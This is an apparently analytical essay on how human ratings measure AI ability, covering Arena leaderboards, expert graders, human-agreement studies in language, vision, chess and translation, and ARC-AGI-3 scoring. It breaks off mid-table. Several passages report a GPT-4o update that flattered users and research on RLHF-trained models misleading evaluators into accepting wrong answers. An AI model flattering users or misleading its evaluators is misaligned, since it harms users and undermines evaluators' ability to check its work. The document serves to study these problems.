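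If voters had no preference about style and noticed a quarter of the differences, A would get 50.5% of votes, a lead of three or four rating points. A 95% confidence interval would exclude a tie only after about 38,000 votes between A and B. Arena's total averages roughly 43,000 votes per listed model, spread over all of that model's opponents.

Ratings at the top of the leaderboard are close enough for a preference for one model's style to affect the ranking. In November 2026, the first-place model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points, 34 more than the model in fifteenth place. That gap corresponds to winning about 55% of votes between the two. A 60–40 preference for one model's style is equivalent to about 70 points.

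The example is harsher than real voting in some respects. Many prompts have no single right answer, and people who ask hard questions in their own field may notice more than a quarter of the mistakes. Models also make more mistakes on harder prompts, so there are more to notice. In November 2025, Arena introduced a ranking based on the most expert-level 5.5% of prompts, and reported that these prompts separate the models more sharply.

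### Adjusting for style

Arena's operators have long known that presentation affects votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that then ran the site added style to the Bradley–Terry formula. If A and B have strengths a and b, the adjusted version is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − γz)),

where z is the difference in some feature of style, such as length, and γ is the effect of that feature on votes. A computer estimates γ together with all the models' strengths. For length, z is the difference between the two answers divided by their combined length, which LMSYS then rescales. An extra 20 tokens (word fragments) therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

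Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text each had coefficients of about 0.03 or less. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by that much wins 56% of votes against an equally strong opponent, an advantage of about 43 points. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from sixth place to eighteenth and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

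Arena later added tone and emojis to the features it controls for, using a language model to label each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, so the 60–40 split in the worked example is plausible. Controlling for these features moved Grok-3 down and Claude 3.7 up.

In the worked example, a perfect adjustment would turn A's 66-point deficit into a lead of three or four points. This would correct the order, but A would still get no credit for the three quarters of differences that voters missed. Real adjustments are imperfect because they rely on observed votes rather than a controlled experiment. LMSYS gives the example of answers that set out their reasoning, which may be both longer and more often correct. Subtracting the effect of length could remove some of the credit for being right.

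Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In May 2026, it began counting votes from a new kind of comparison that interrupts an ordinary chat with one model. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to its ranking formula for each bias, but such corrections can only deal with biases that somebody has thought to look for.

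Chat preferences can differ greatly from other measures of ability. In Arena's November 2026 ranking, a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o was in 101st place, above GPT-5.2 in 108th and GPT-5 in 113th, both set to high reasoning effort. The two newer models are much stronger at mathematics and programming. Chance may explain part of the order, since neighbouring models in the middle of the table can have nearly equal ratings, so Arena reports a range of possible ranks for each model. The leaderboard is also meant to find the best model for everyday chat, and many people may prefer ChatGPT-4o for that, so the list should not be treated as a ranking of reasoning ability.

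### Voters become harder to please

The adjustments assume that people's standards stay the same from one month to the next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen pairs of models that had many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Individual voters became stricter over time, so the arrival of new voters cannot fully explain the trend. It also persisted after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty.

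People's choices between two models were steadier. When voters picked a winner, the stronger model's share of those votes showed no trend in 2024.

A benchmark based on approval alone could therefore have missed most of the progress in this period. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have beaten an average one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet across the whole site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in the first month and 20.6% in the last. As the models improved, voters came to expect more of them or began to read their answers more closely.

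Benchmark makers can correct for this by keeping some old models in the test and measuring how much more harshly people judge them over time. When Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. This correction makes approval scores comparable across months, but it does not make them more sensitive to hidden mistakes. Stable head-to-head votes are not evidence that people notice those mistakes either, since a lasting preference for long answers would produce equally stable results.

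### When developers train for approval

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with an Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that differed from the one Meta released. Arena called the experimental entry "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score and added the released version to the leaderboard. In November 2026, that version ranked 260th, eight places below Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in 2024.

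The experimental version also dropped when Arena controlled for tone and emojis, so part of its advantage came from its style. This doesn't show that it was less capable than the released version, since it may have been equally knowledgeable and much more pleasant to talk to. The case does show that a developer can raise a model's rating by training it to win votes, and that buyers can't assume the model on sale is the one that was rated. By September 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, had a policy that limited its leaderboard to generally available models (LMArena, 2025).

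The same month, OpenAI ran into a related problem when it released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

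In a trial before release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

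People could recognise the flattery without superhuman ability. The trial recorded whether users liked individual responses, which is a poor guide to whether they would want such a model over weeks of use. Longer trials could fix this fault, but they would help less with mistakes that users never discover.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accept a model's wrong answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for responses that people approve of. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a working program. After RLHF, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs, while the models became no better at the tasks.

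In the voting example, this would mean that the share of differences voters notice falls below a quarter as developers train on votes. The size of the effect in 2024 is weak evidence of its size in current models or with evaluators who have more time, but the incentive is the same whenever developers reward a model for approval.

### Expert raters

Specialists should notice more mistakes than ordinary users. In GDPval, OpenAI's test built from work tasks in 44 occupations, professionals from each occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At the launch in September 2025, they judged the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the human in 47.6% of comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

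The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison has a correct verdict, even if nobody knows it, the agreement bound from the discussion of answer keys limits the graders' average accuracy to √0.71, or about 84%. If their agreement stayed at that level, even a model whose work was always better would win at most about 84% of single comparisons. This limit would probably rise as the model's lead grew, because graders agree more easily on large differences, but not if the model's advantages were too subtle for them to notice.

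A more recent test found human experts well ahead. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 specialists wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, based on cases they had worked on, each with a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Two specialists then marked every response from six models without knowing which model had written it. They used the checklist, gave marks from 1 to 5 for qualities such as reasoning, and ranked the responses by preference. Marking the six responses to one question took about five hours.

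A response solved the question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and its marks averaged at least 3. Claude Fable 5 solved 56.9% of the questions, GPT-5.5 51.3% and the weakest model, Mistral Large, 18.4%. The authors also answered 33 of the questions themselves and solved 92.4% of them. The graders preferred the human answer to all six models' answers in 74% of rankings, compared with the one in seven expected by chance.

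Some of that gap comes from the design. The person who wrote the human answer had also written the checklist, so they knew what the graders would look for. The checklist writers also had to revise each question or checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, met no more than 60% of the points, which took about thirty attempts on average. This selected questions that are hard for language models, and no similar filter removed questions that are hard for people.

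The comparison between models is more reliable, even though individual graders often disagreed. For the preference rankings, Arnal and colleagues report a Kendall correlation of 0.34 between graders. Ignoring ties, two graders therefore put a pair of models in the same order about 67% of the time. For rankings based on the checklist, the correlation was 0.43, or about 72% agreement. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of the effect of this disagreement, and 150 questions would have been enough to establish the order of the six models with high confidence. The ten strictest graders and the ten most lenient gave nearly the same ranking as the whole group, except that the strictest did not clearly separate the top two models.

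These results show that experts can tell strong models apart while the experts' own work is still better, but not whether they still can once the models outperform them. A checklist records what its author thought a good answer should contain, so a model would lose marks for omitting points that its better plan made unnecessary. The preference ranking has no such list, but a grader would still need to recognise that the unfamiliar plan was better.

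### Where human ratings remain valid

Graders may well be able to judge systems that outperform them, since people often recognise quality that they could not produce. Someone who cannot design a chair can still tell which of two is more comfortable. Arnal and colleagues make a similar point about professional work, which has no single perfect answer but does have a standard that practitioners can recognise. Choosing between two responses is easier still, because the rater doesn't have to decide how good either one is.

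Individual raters also don't need to be reliable. In the voting example without a style preference, each vote had only a 50.5% chance of favouring the more accurate model, but a million such votes would still put the two models in the right order almost every time. The raters must be at least slightly better than chance, and they must not all make the same mistakes.

This argument applies well to work whose faults the rater can notice in the time available, such as a web page, a short program that the rater can run, or a business plan in the rater's own field. It does not apply when nearly everyone would miss the faults, because adding more voters then only measures their shared taste more precisely. For example, a visitor who asks about medicines cannot see faults in the answer that a pharmacist would notice.

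The argument for human ratings is even stronger when people's response is part of what the benchmark measures. No expert can show that an audience was wrong about which of two jokes it found funnier. Ratings would therefore still be valid for a model funnier than every professional comedian, and they would keep rising with its ability as long as audiences preferred its new jokes to its old ones.

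When style is part of the ability being measured, adjusting for it can remove something that voters rightly value. In Arena's tone study, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them for fun, and choose the answer that does it properly. The unadjusted ranking is probably more useful to someone looking for an entertaining chatbot.

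People's responses can settle whether a text is funny, moving, pleasant or easy to read, but only partly whether it is helpful. A student may enjoy an explanation but still be unable to solve the next problem, and the users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o liked it at first. To measure whether a text helped people after they read it, a benchmark needs their later judgement or a record of how they did.

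Many tasks combine the two kinds of quality. The visitor with the medicines is the right person to judge which answer was clearer and kinder, but not which was safer. A single vote mixes these judgements, but a benchmark could separate them by having patients rate clarity and pharmacists rate safety.

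## When stronger models agree less with people

Anyone who scores a model by its agreement with people assumes that better models agree with people more. Researchers can test this assumption in fields that have a second measure of ability, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word of a text or how often a chess program wins. Agreement with people keeps rising with ability in some of these fields, but in others it levels off or starts to fall.

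### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely played at that stage because it lets the opponent take territory along the edge. One English-language commentator, a top-ranked professional, called the move very strange, and the other first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned to predict experts' moves from records of human games before it practised against itself, so it could estimate how likely an expert was to play there, and DeepMind's team reported that its estimate was one in 10,000. AlphaGo's search favoured the move anyway, and the program won the game and later the match, 4–1.

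Go players now often describe the move as brilliant, but AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that it was. Suppose AlphaGo would have won 80% of games after a good move and 75% after a slightly bad one. A win is then only 1.07 times as likely if the move was good, so an undecided observer should raise their probability that it was good from 50% to about 52%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, someone would have to play out about 1,100 games from each move.

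AlphaGo's disagreement with the experts has three possible explanations. The experts may have been wrong, in which case AlphaGo would win more often after move 37 than after the move they preferred. The two moves may have been equally good, in which case the win rates would be the same. Or the program and the experts may have had different objectives. AlphaGo's training rewarded all wins equally, whatever the margin, while a human player may prefer a comfortable lead. If that was the reason, a version of AlphaGo trained to win by as many points as possible should choose a different move.

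The same explanations apply when other models disagree with people, although few fields have a test as clean as playing out the game.

### Reading times

People read a word faster when they expect it. Oh and Schuler used this effect to compare language models with human readers in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022). A language model gives each possible next word a probability. If the word that comes next had probability p, its surprisal is −log₂ p. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 has about 10 bits. If a model's expectations resemble a reader's, people should slow down at words with high surprisal.

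Oh and Schuler used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time, pressing a key for each word, and from ten people whose eye movements were recorded as they read 67 newspaper editorials. They first predicted these times from simple features such as word length, then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved. They did this for 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Within each family, the models that were better at predicting text were worse at predicting reading times, and the smallest model predicted them best.

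The larger models were worst on names, nouns and adjectives, which people read more slowly than the models' surprisal implied. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". A model that has memorised the answer gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers don't know where Presley was born and slow down. Oh and Linzen also attribute the mismatch to the models' memory of the text in front of them. When a long passage is repeated, a model can predict the second copy almost perfectly, while people speed up much less than those predictions would imply.

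Studies of smaller and older models had found that stronger models agree more with people, because they covered only the rising part of the curve. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that agreement peaks at about two billion tokens of training text for most models of modern size. Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while an English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million by the age of 12.

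The larger models predict the next word more accurately than people do. But a reading time isn't a prediction, so a reader who pauses at "Tupelo" hasn't made a mistake. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, argue that reading times mainly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. The eyes rest on a word for less than a quarter of a second on average, and the brain has to prepare the next eye movement well before that time is up, which leaves little time to use the whole preceding text.

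To test this, Michaelov and Levy counted word sequences in collections of up to trillions of tokens. The frequencies of single words and word pairs correlated with reading times better than those of longer sequences did, and using larger collections did not weaken this correlation. The researchers also followed a family of models through training. The models' surprisal usually matched reading times best at about the point where it was closest to these simple statistics, and the match declined as the models learned more complex patterns. This supports the idea that models and readers have different objectives, since models learn to use everything that helps predict the next word and readers apparently don't.

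Language models process text through a stack of layers, and the earlier layers may also hold more human-like predictions than the last one, which is the only one the earlier studies used. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) extracted next-word probabilities from every layer of 21 models. When the best layer was used, larger models matched human data as well as smaller ones or better. Surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of the key-press data for the ten stories more than three times as much as surprisal from the last fifth. The last layers did best on a slower task, in which people chose the more plausible of two continuations. How human-like a large model appears therefore depends on both the layer and the human measure.

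The decline does not occur in every text either. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models on the same 30 billion tokens and compared them with eye-tracking data for three kinds of text in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*. The table gives the improvement in predicting the total time readers spent on each word. The three datasets differ in size, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

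| Text | 14M parameters | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Agreement was still rising at the largest model size for the novel, but it peaked at a small or medium size for the news and encyclopedia passages. Zhu and colleagues found that models closer to simple word statistics tended to fit better on those passages, but the novel did not follow this pattern well. This may be because a novel depends less on the names and facts that large models memorise, though the study did not test this.

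There is also evidence against the memory explanation. If large models remember the preceding text too well, giving them a human-like memory should make them better at predicting reading times. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that it makes them worse.

An experiment could separate lack of knowledge from a difference in objective by having the same people read a text and also guess its next words without time pressure. If their guesses resembled a large model's and their reading times did not, the reading times would be measuring something other than their best prediction. If they could not guess "Tupelo" even without time pressure, they lacked the fact. Rare words are hard to test this way, since Oh and Linzen estimate that comparing two unlikely words reliably could take many millions of participants. *The Depth of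 a Prediction* (2026) proposes a different kind of experiment, which would vary how much computation a prediction needs while keeping its probability fixed. Across the study's eight English datasets, people spent longer on words for which models' predictions stabilize only in later layers, even when the words were equally surprising.

### Images

*Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues, 2022) found a similar rise and fall in vision. Raters had looked at a small image patch and two distorted copies, and had picked the copy that looked closer to the original. Kumar and colleagues checked which copy a neural network represented as closer, and scored it by the share of raters who had made the same choice. People score only 73.9 out of 100 because they often disagree with one another, and an untrained network already scores 64.3, so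 a difference of one point matters.

They measured ability by accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained 722 networks on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which makes the task harder than usual. Agreement with the raters was highest among networks with 20–40% accuracy. ResNet-18, a fairly small network, was 52.0% accurate and had an agreement score of 68.5. EfficientNet-B5 was more accurate, at 66.3%, but had a lower agreement score of 67.2.

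Kumar and colleagues found no correlation between a network's sensitivity to distortions and its agreement with people. They were testing whether better classifiers agree less with people because they learn to ignore blur and noise, since a blurred photo of a dog should still be labelled "dog". They did not identify the cause of the lower agreement.

The raters could hardly have been wrong, since the test measured which patches looked similar to them. The disagreement more plausibly comes from the training objective, because ImageNet training rewards correct labels rather than a sense of similarity. If so, training on human similarity judgements should restore agreement without making a network less capable. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes a method that adjusts a network's internal representation to fit people's judgements, while performance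 on other tasks stays the same or improves slightly.

More recent work compares networks with brains as well as with people's judgements. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, tested how well networks predict the activity of neurons that monkeys use to recognise objects. The predictions improved as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, up to about 70% accuracy, and then got worse. In a second comparison, covering several hundred networks, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

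Linsley and colleagues also had people mark the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object. The most accurate networks relied more on other parts, including backgrounds and watermarks. A watermark can be a useful clue in a test if pictures of the same object often come from the same source, but it has nothing to do with the object itself. Erasing watermarks and changing backgrounds would show whether the networks need these clues. If accuracy fell sharply, the ImageNet score had overstated the network's ability to recognise objects. If accuracy changed little, the network had a method that differs from people's but still works.

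Other evidence from vision shows agreement and ability rising together. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions and compared their mistakes with those of primates, to see whether both confused the same objects. With more training computation C, this agreement kept rising along the curve

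agreement = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06),

where C is measured in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. The curve approaches perfect agreement, but very slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000 times as much computation, so the prediction of perfect agreement extends far beyond the networks they trained.

In the same study, agreement with neurons levelled off at about 0.48. Neither study found that agreement with neurons keeps improving, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Gokce and Schrimpf trained every network from scratch, mostly on standard image collections, while many of Linsley and colleagues' networks had first learned from internet-scale data. This may be why one study found a plateau and the other a decline.

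### Chess

In chess, stronger programs usually agree with people more. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, counted how often programs chose the same move as the human player in positions from online games. They grouped players into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. They tested Stockfish, a conventional chess program, with different limits on how many moves ahead it could search, and Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, at different stages of its training. The table gives each version's match rate in the band where that rate was highest.

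| Program | Weakest version | | | | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (search depth 1, 5, 9, 11, 15) | 39.1% | 35.4% | 39.8% | 40.6% | 41.1% |
| Leela (internal rating 1000, 1600, 2200, 2700, 3200) | 26.3% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 40.2% | 46.0% |

Leela's match rate rises throughout. Stockfish's dips at first and then nearly levels off, although its playing strength keeps increasing. The strongest version of Stockfish still predicts a weak player's moves better than the weaker versions do.

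This makes sense because people are also trying to win and often find a good move, and a stronger program chooses good moves more often. All the programs tended to match people better when the human move was good. A program weakened by a shallow search also makes mistakes, but not the same ones people make.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested the effect of the training objective. They built Maia, a program based on AlphaZero's architecture, and trained it on records of human games to predict people's moves. Maia matched those moves up to 52.9% of the time, more than any version of Leela. When they let Maia search ahead, which makes such programs play better, it matched people 5 to 10 percentage points less often.

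Stronger play increases agreement with people when a program becomes less random, as Leela did in training, but can reduce it when the program already imitates people well.

A mismatch between two players' chess moves often means only that the position has several good moves. The strongest versions of Leela and Stockfish in the test chose the same move in 47% of positions. This is about the same as Leela's best match rate with human amateurs, although both programs play far better than those amateurs. If every mismatch meant a mistake, at least one of the two programs would be wrong in more than half of the positions.

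One can estimate the chance of winning after each move to find out whether the player or the program was wrong. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance by at least 10 percentage points. If the program's move and the player's move give almost the same chance, neither is clearly better. These estimates came from Stockfish, so a fair test of Stockfish's own choices should use a different strong program or play out the games.

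### Translation

In translation, developers use automatic metrics, programs that score translations, as a cheap substitute for human raters. These metrics now often agree with human raters as well as other raters do, but it's harder to tell whether this makes them better judges, because the field usually has no way to measure a metric's quality other than its agreement with people.

*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) treated one group of experienced raters as the truth and compared automatic metrics and other groups of raters against it on seven test sets from 2020 to 2024. On English–German translations from 2020, the best of the other human groups scored 96.5% for ranking translation systems in the same order as the reference group, while the metric BLEURT scored 86.8%. On English–Spanish translations from 2024, the metric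 CometKiwi scored 86.1% and a second human group 80.1%. The second group in the Spanish test used a less detailed rating method than the reference group, so comparing the two years doesn't cleanly measure progress. But metrics often ranked level with or above human groups in other tests.

A metric that agrees with one group of raters better than a second group does may be the better judge of quality. Suppose each rater's score is a translation's true quality plus an independent error, and two raters' scores correlate at 0.49. Each rater's scores then correlate with true quality at √0.49 = 0.70. If a metric correlates with one rater at 0.60, and its errors are independent of that rater's, it correlates with true quality at 0.60/0.70 = 0.86, which makes it a better judge than either rater. Even a perfect metric would correlate with one rater at only 0.70, so a correlation clearly above that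 would mean the metric had picked up some of the rater's errors.

Metrics can agree closely with human raters because many of them learn from earlier human ratings. Proietti and colleagues cite a metric that reached exceptionally high agreement after its developers trained it to imitate the raters themselves. Their own results held when they used other groups of raters as the reference, which makes it less likely that the metrics had copied one group's habits. The metrics could still have copied habits that all the groups share.

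Some of the test sets may also have been too easy. A metric that judges only fluency ranked level with a group of human raters on one measure and above it on another. Fluency is a poor guide to whether a translation has the right meaning, so the translations in that test probably differed mainly in fluency. Proietti and colleagues conclude that claims of human parity are premature, and they recommend harder test sets and better human ratings.

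The raters' skill also matters. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine translations. Machine translation has since improved, but *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2025) still found that raters' qualifications and the time they spent strongly affected the results. In its English–Russian study, the best systems were more accurate than human translators but less fluent. A metric and a rater could therefore disagree about such a system because they weigh accuracy and fluency differently, even if neither overlooked an error.

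Test makers could tell these cases apart by planting errors in good translations, such as a wrong number or the wrong sense of a word. They would then know which translation was worse without asking the raters. If a metric found more of the planted errors than people did, it would be better at that part of judging translations. Proietti and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that metrics can miss such errors.

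A clear definition can serve the same purpose. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), annotators chose which of two translations followed the English source's grammar and vocabulary more closely. The researchers reviewed the cases where annotators disagreed with each other and found that the automatic measures consistently matched the definition. They conclude that these measures are probably better than people at this task. Because they reviewed only those cases, they could not have found mistakes that all the annotators made.

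### Human likeness as a separate goal

Most of these measures were not meant to rank models by ability. Psychologists compare surprisal with reading times to learn how people read, and for that purpose a model should have trouble where readers do. Oh and Linzen therefore recommend training models on less text and giving them more human-like memories, though they regard superhuman prediction as harmless or even desirable in many practical applications. If the reading-time test were used to measure ability, it would rank the smallest GPT-2 model above the largest, even though the largest predicts text better.

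Maia can also serve as a practice opponent in a way that a stronger program can't. People learn little from an opponent that beats them every time, and a weakened Stockfish makes mistakes no person would. A program that predicts human moves can play more like a person at a chosen level. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a related network to predict when a player was about to blunder, which could help a chess teacher find the positions students need to practise. For both uses, the right test is how well the program predicts people's moves, including the bad ones.

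## Human performance as the unit of measurement

In some benchmarks, a program rather than a person checks whether the system has finished a task, and the unit of measurement comes from human attempts, such as the number of moves or hours people needed. Raters who miss mistakes or prefer a friendly tone can't distort such a score. But the unit exists only for tasks people can do, and some of these scales are designed to stop at the human level.

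### How ARC-AGI-3 turns play into a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has several levels, and a program detects when the player has completed one.

The scoring rule in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) rewards a system for using few actions. Only moves that affect the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them. The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes roughly the middle one as the baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the system needs a, then

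level score = (h/a)²,

where the rule treats any ratio above 1.15 as 1.15. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that never completes the level gets nothing. Later levels count for more, since level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the system completed, so the maximum is 100%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

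Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. A system completes the first four in 20, 40, 20 and 40 actions and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 100%, 25% and 0%, and its score for the game is

(1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 100 + 4 × 25 + 5 × 0)/15 = 36.7%.

The text of the published rule limits a level's score to 115%, but the formula squares the 1.15, which allows 132%. The difference affects what a perfect score means, because extra credit on one level can make up for slow play on another. In the five-level game, a system with the maximum score on the first four levels could still get 100% overall while using 20% more actions than the baseline on the last level under the text's limit, or 68% more under the formula's.

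The Foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. Up to eight may have failed. A typical participant would score below 100%, because failed levels count as zero and some people who complete a level need more actions than the baseline. The baseline for a late level also comes only from people who reached it.

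### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gave two scores for the model on the same set of games. The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember from one turn to the next.

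In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so the model can continue them. ARC Prize tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
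| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the adapter with no reasoning beat the Standard harness with maximum reasoning by 34 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which improved once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Much of what the Standard harness measures is therefore how well a model copes with losing its earlier reasoning.

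On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. News reports often compare the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different setup. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models because it gives them all the same interface, and because it believes a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

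Because the ratio is squared, a system that completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, so Astra's 62.7% is not necessarily the share of levels it completed. However, ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so a low score probably reflects levels the model never completed.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer on average. A successor that used 80% fewer would also score about 100%. This ceiling comes from the Foundation's limit on credit for speed, not from human error. The Foundation sets the limit because a system might find a two-action trick on a level that takes people 20 actions, and the resulting ratio of 10 would outweigh its other results.

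ARC Prize could publish the ratio without the limit, which would show further progress for a while. But every level needs a minimum number of actions, so the ratio would still eventually stop rising.

Astra's lead over people also depends on counting actions instead of money. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

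### Definitions that stop at the human level

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Once a system meets this definition, a score based on it cannot measure further improvement. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), has a similar limit. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities, such as reasoning and memory, worth ten points each. A system far better at mathematics than any adult still gets at most ten points for it.

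The limit prevents great strength in one area from hiding a weakness elsewhere. Suppose a system could earn 12 points for each of nine abilities but had no long-term memory. Without a limit, it would total 108 points, more than the adult. With each ability limited to 10 points, it gets 90. A system can therefore score 100 only if it at least matches the adult in every ability. The drawback is that two systems with 100 points may differ enormously.

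A perfect score on one benchmark is also weaker evidence than meeting the whole definition of AGI. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of what people do.

### Measuring difficulty in working hours

METR, a research non-profit, uses a scale with no such upper limit. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task, not how long the system takes.

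METR mainly uses software tasks that a program can mark. It pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. The AI system then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve as

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

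where p is the system's chance of success on a task with human time t. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. A larger α means a more successful system, and β is the amount by which the logarithm of the odds falls each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

The next table gives invented success rates for three systems.

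| System | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% |
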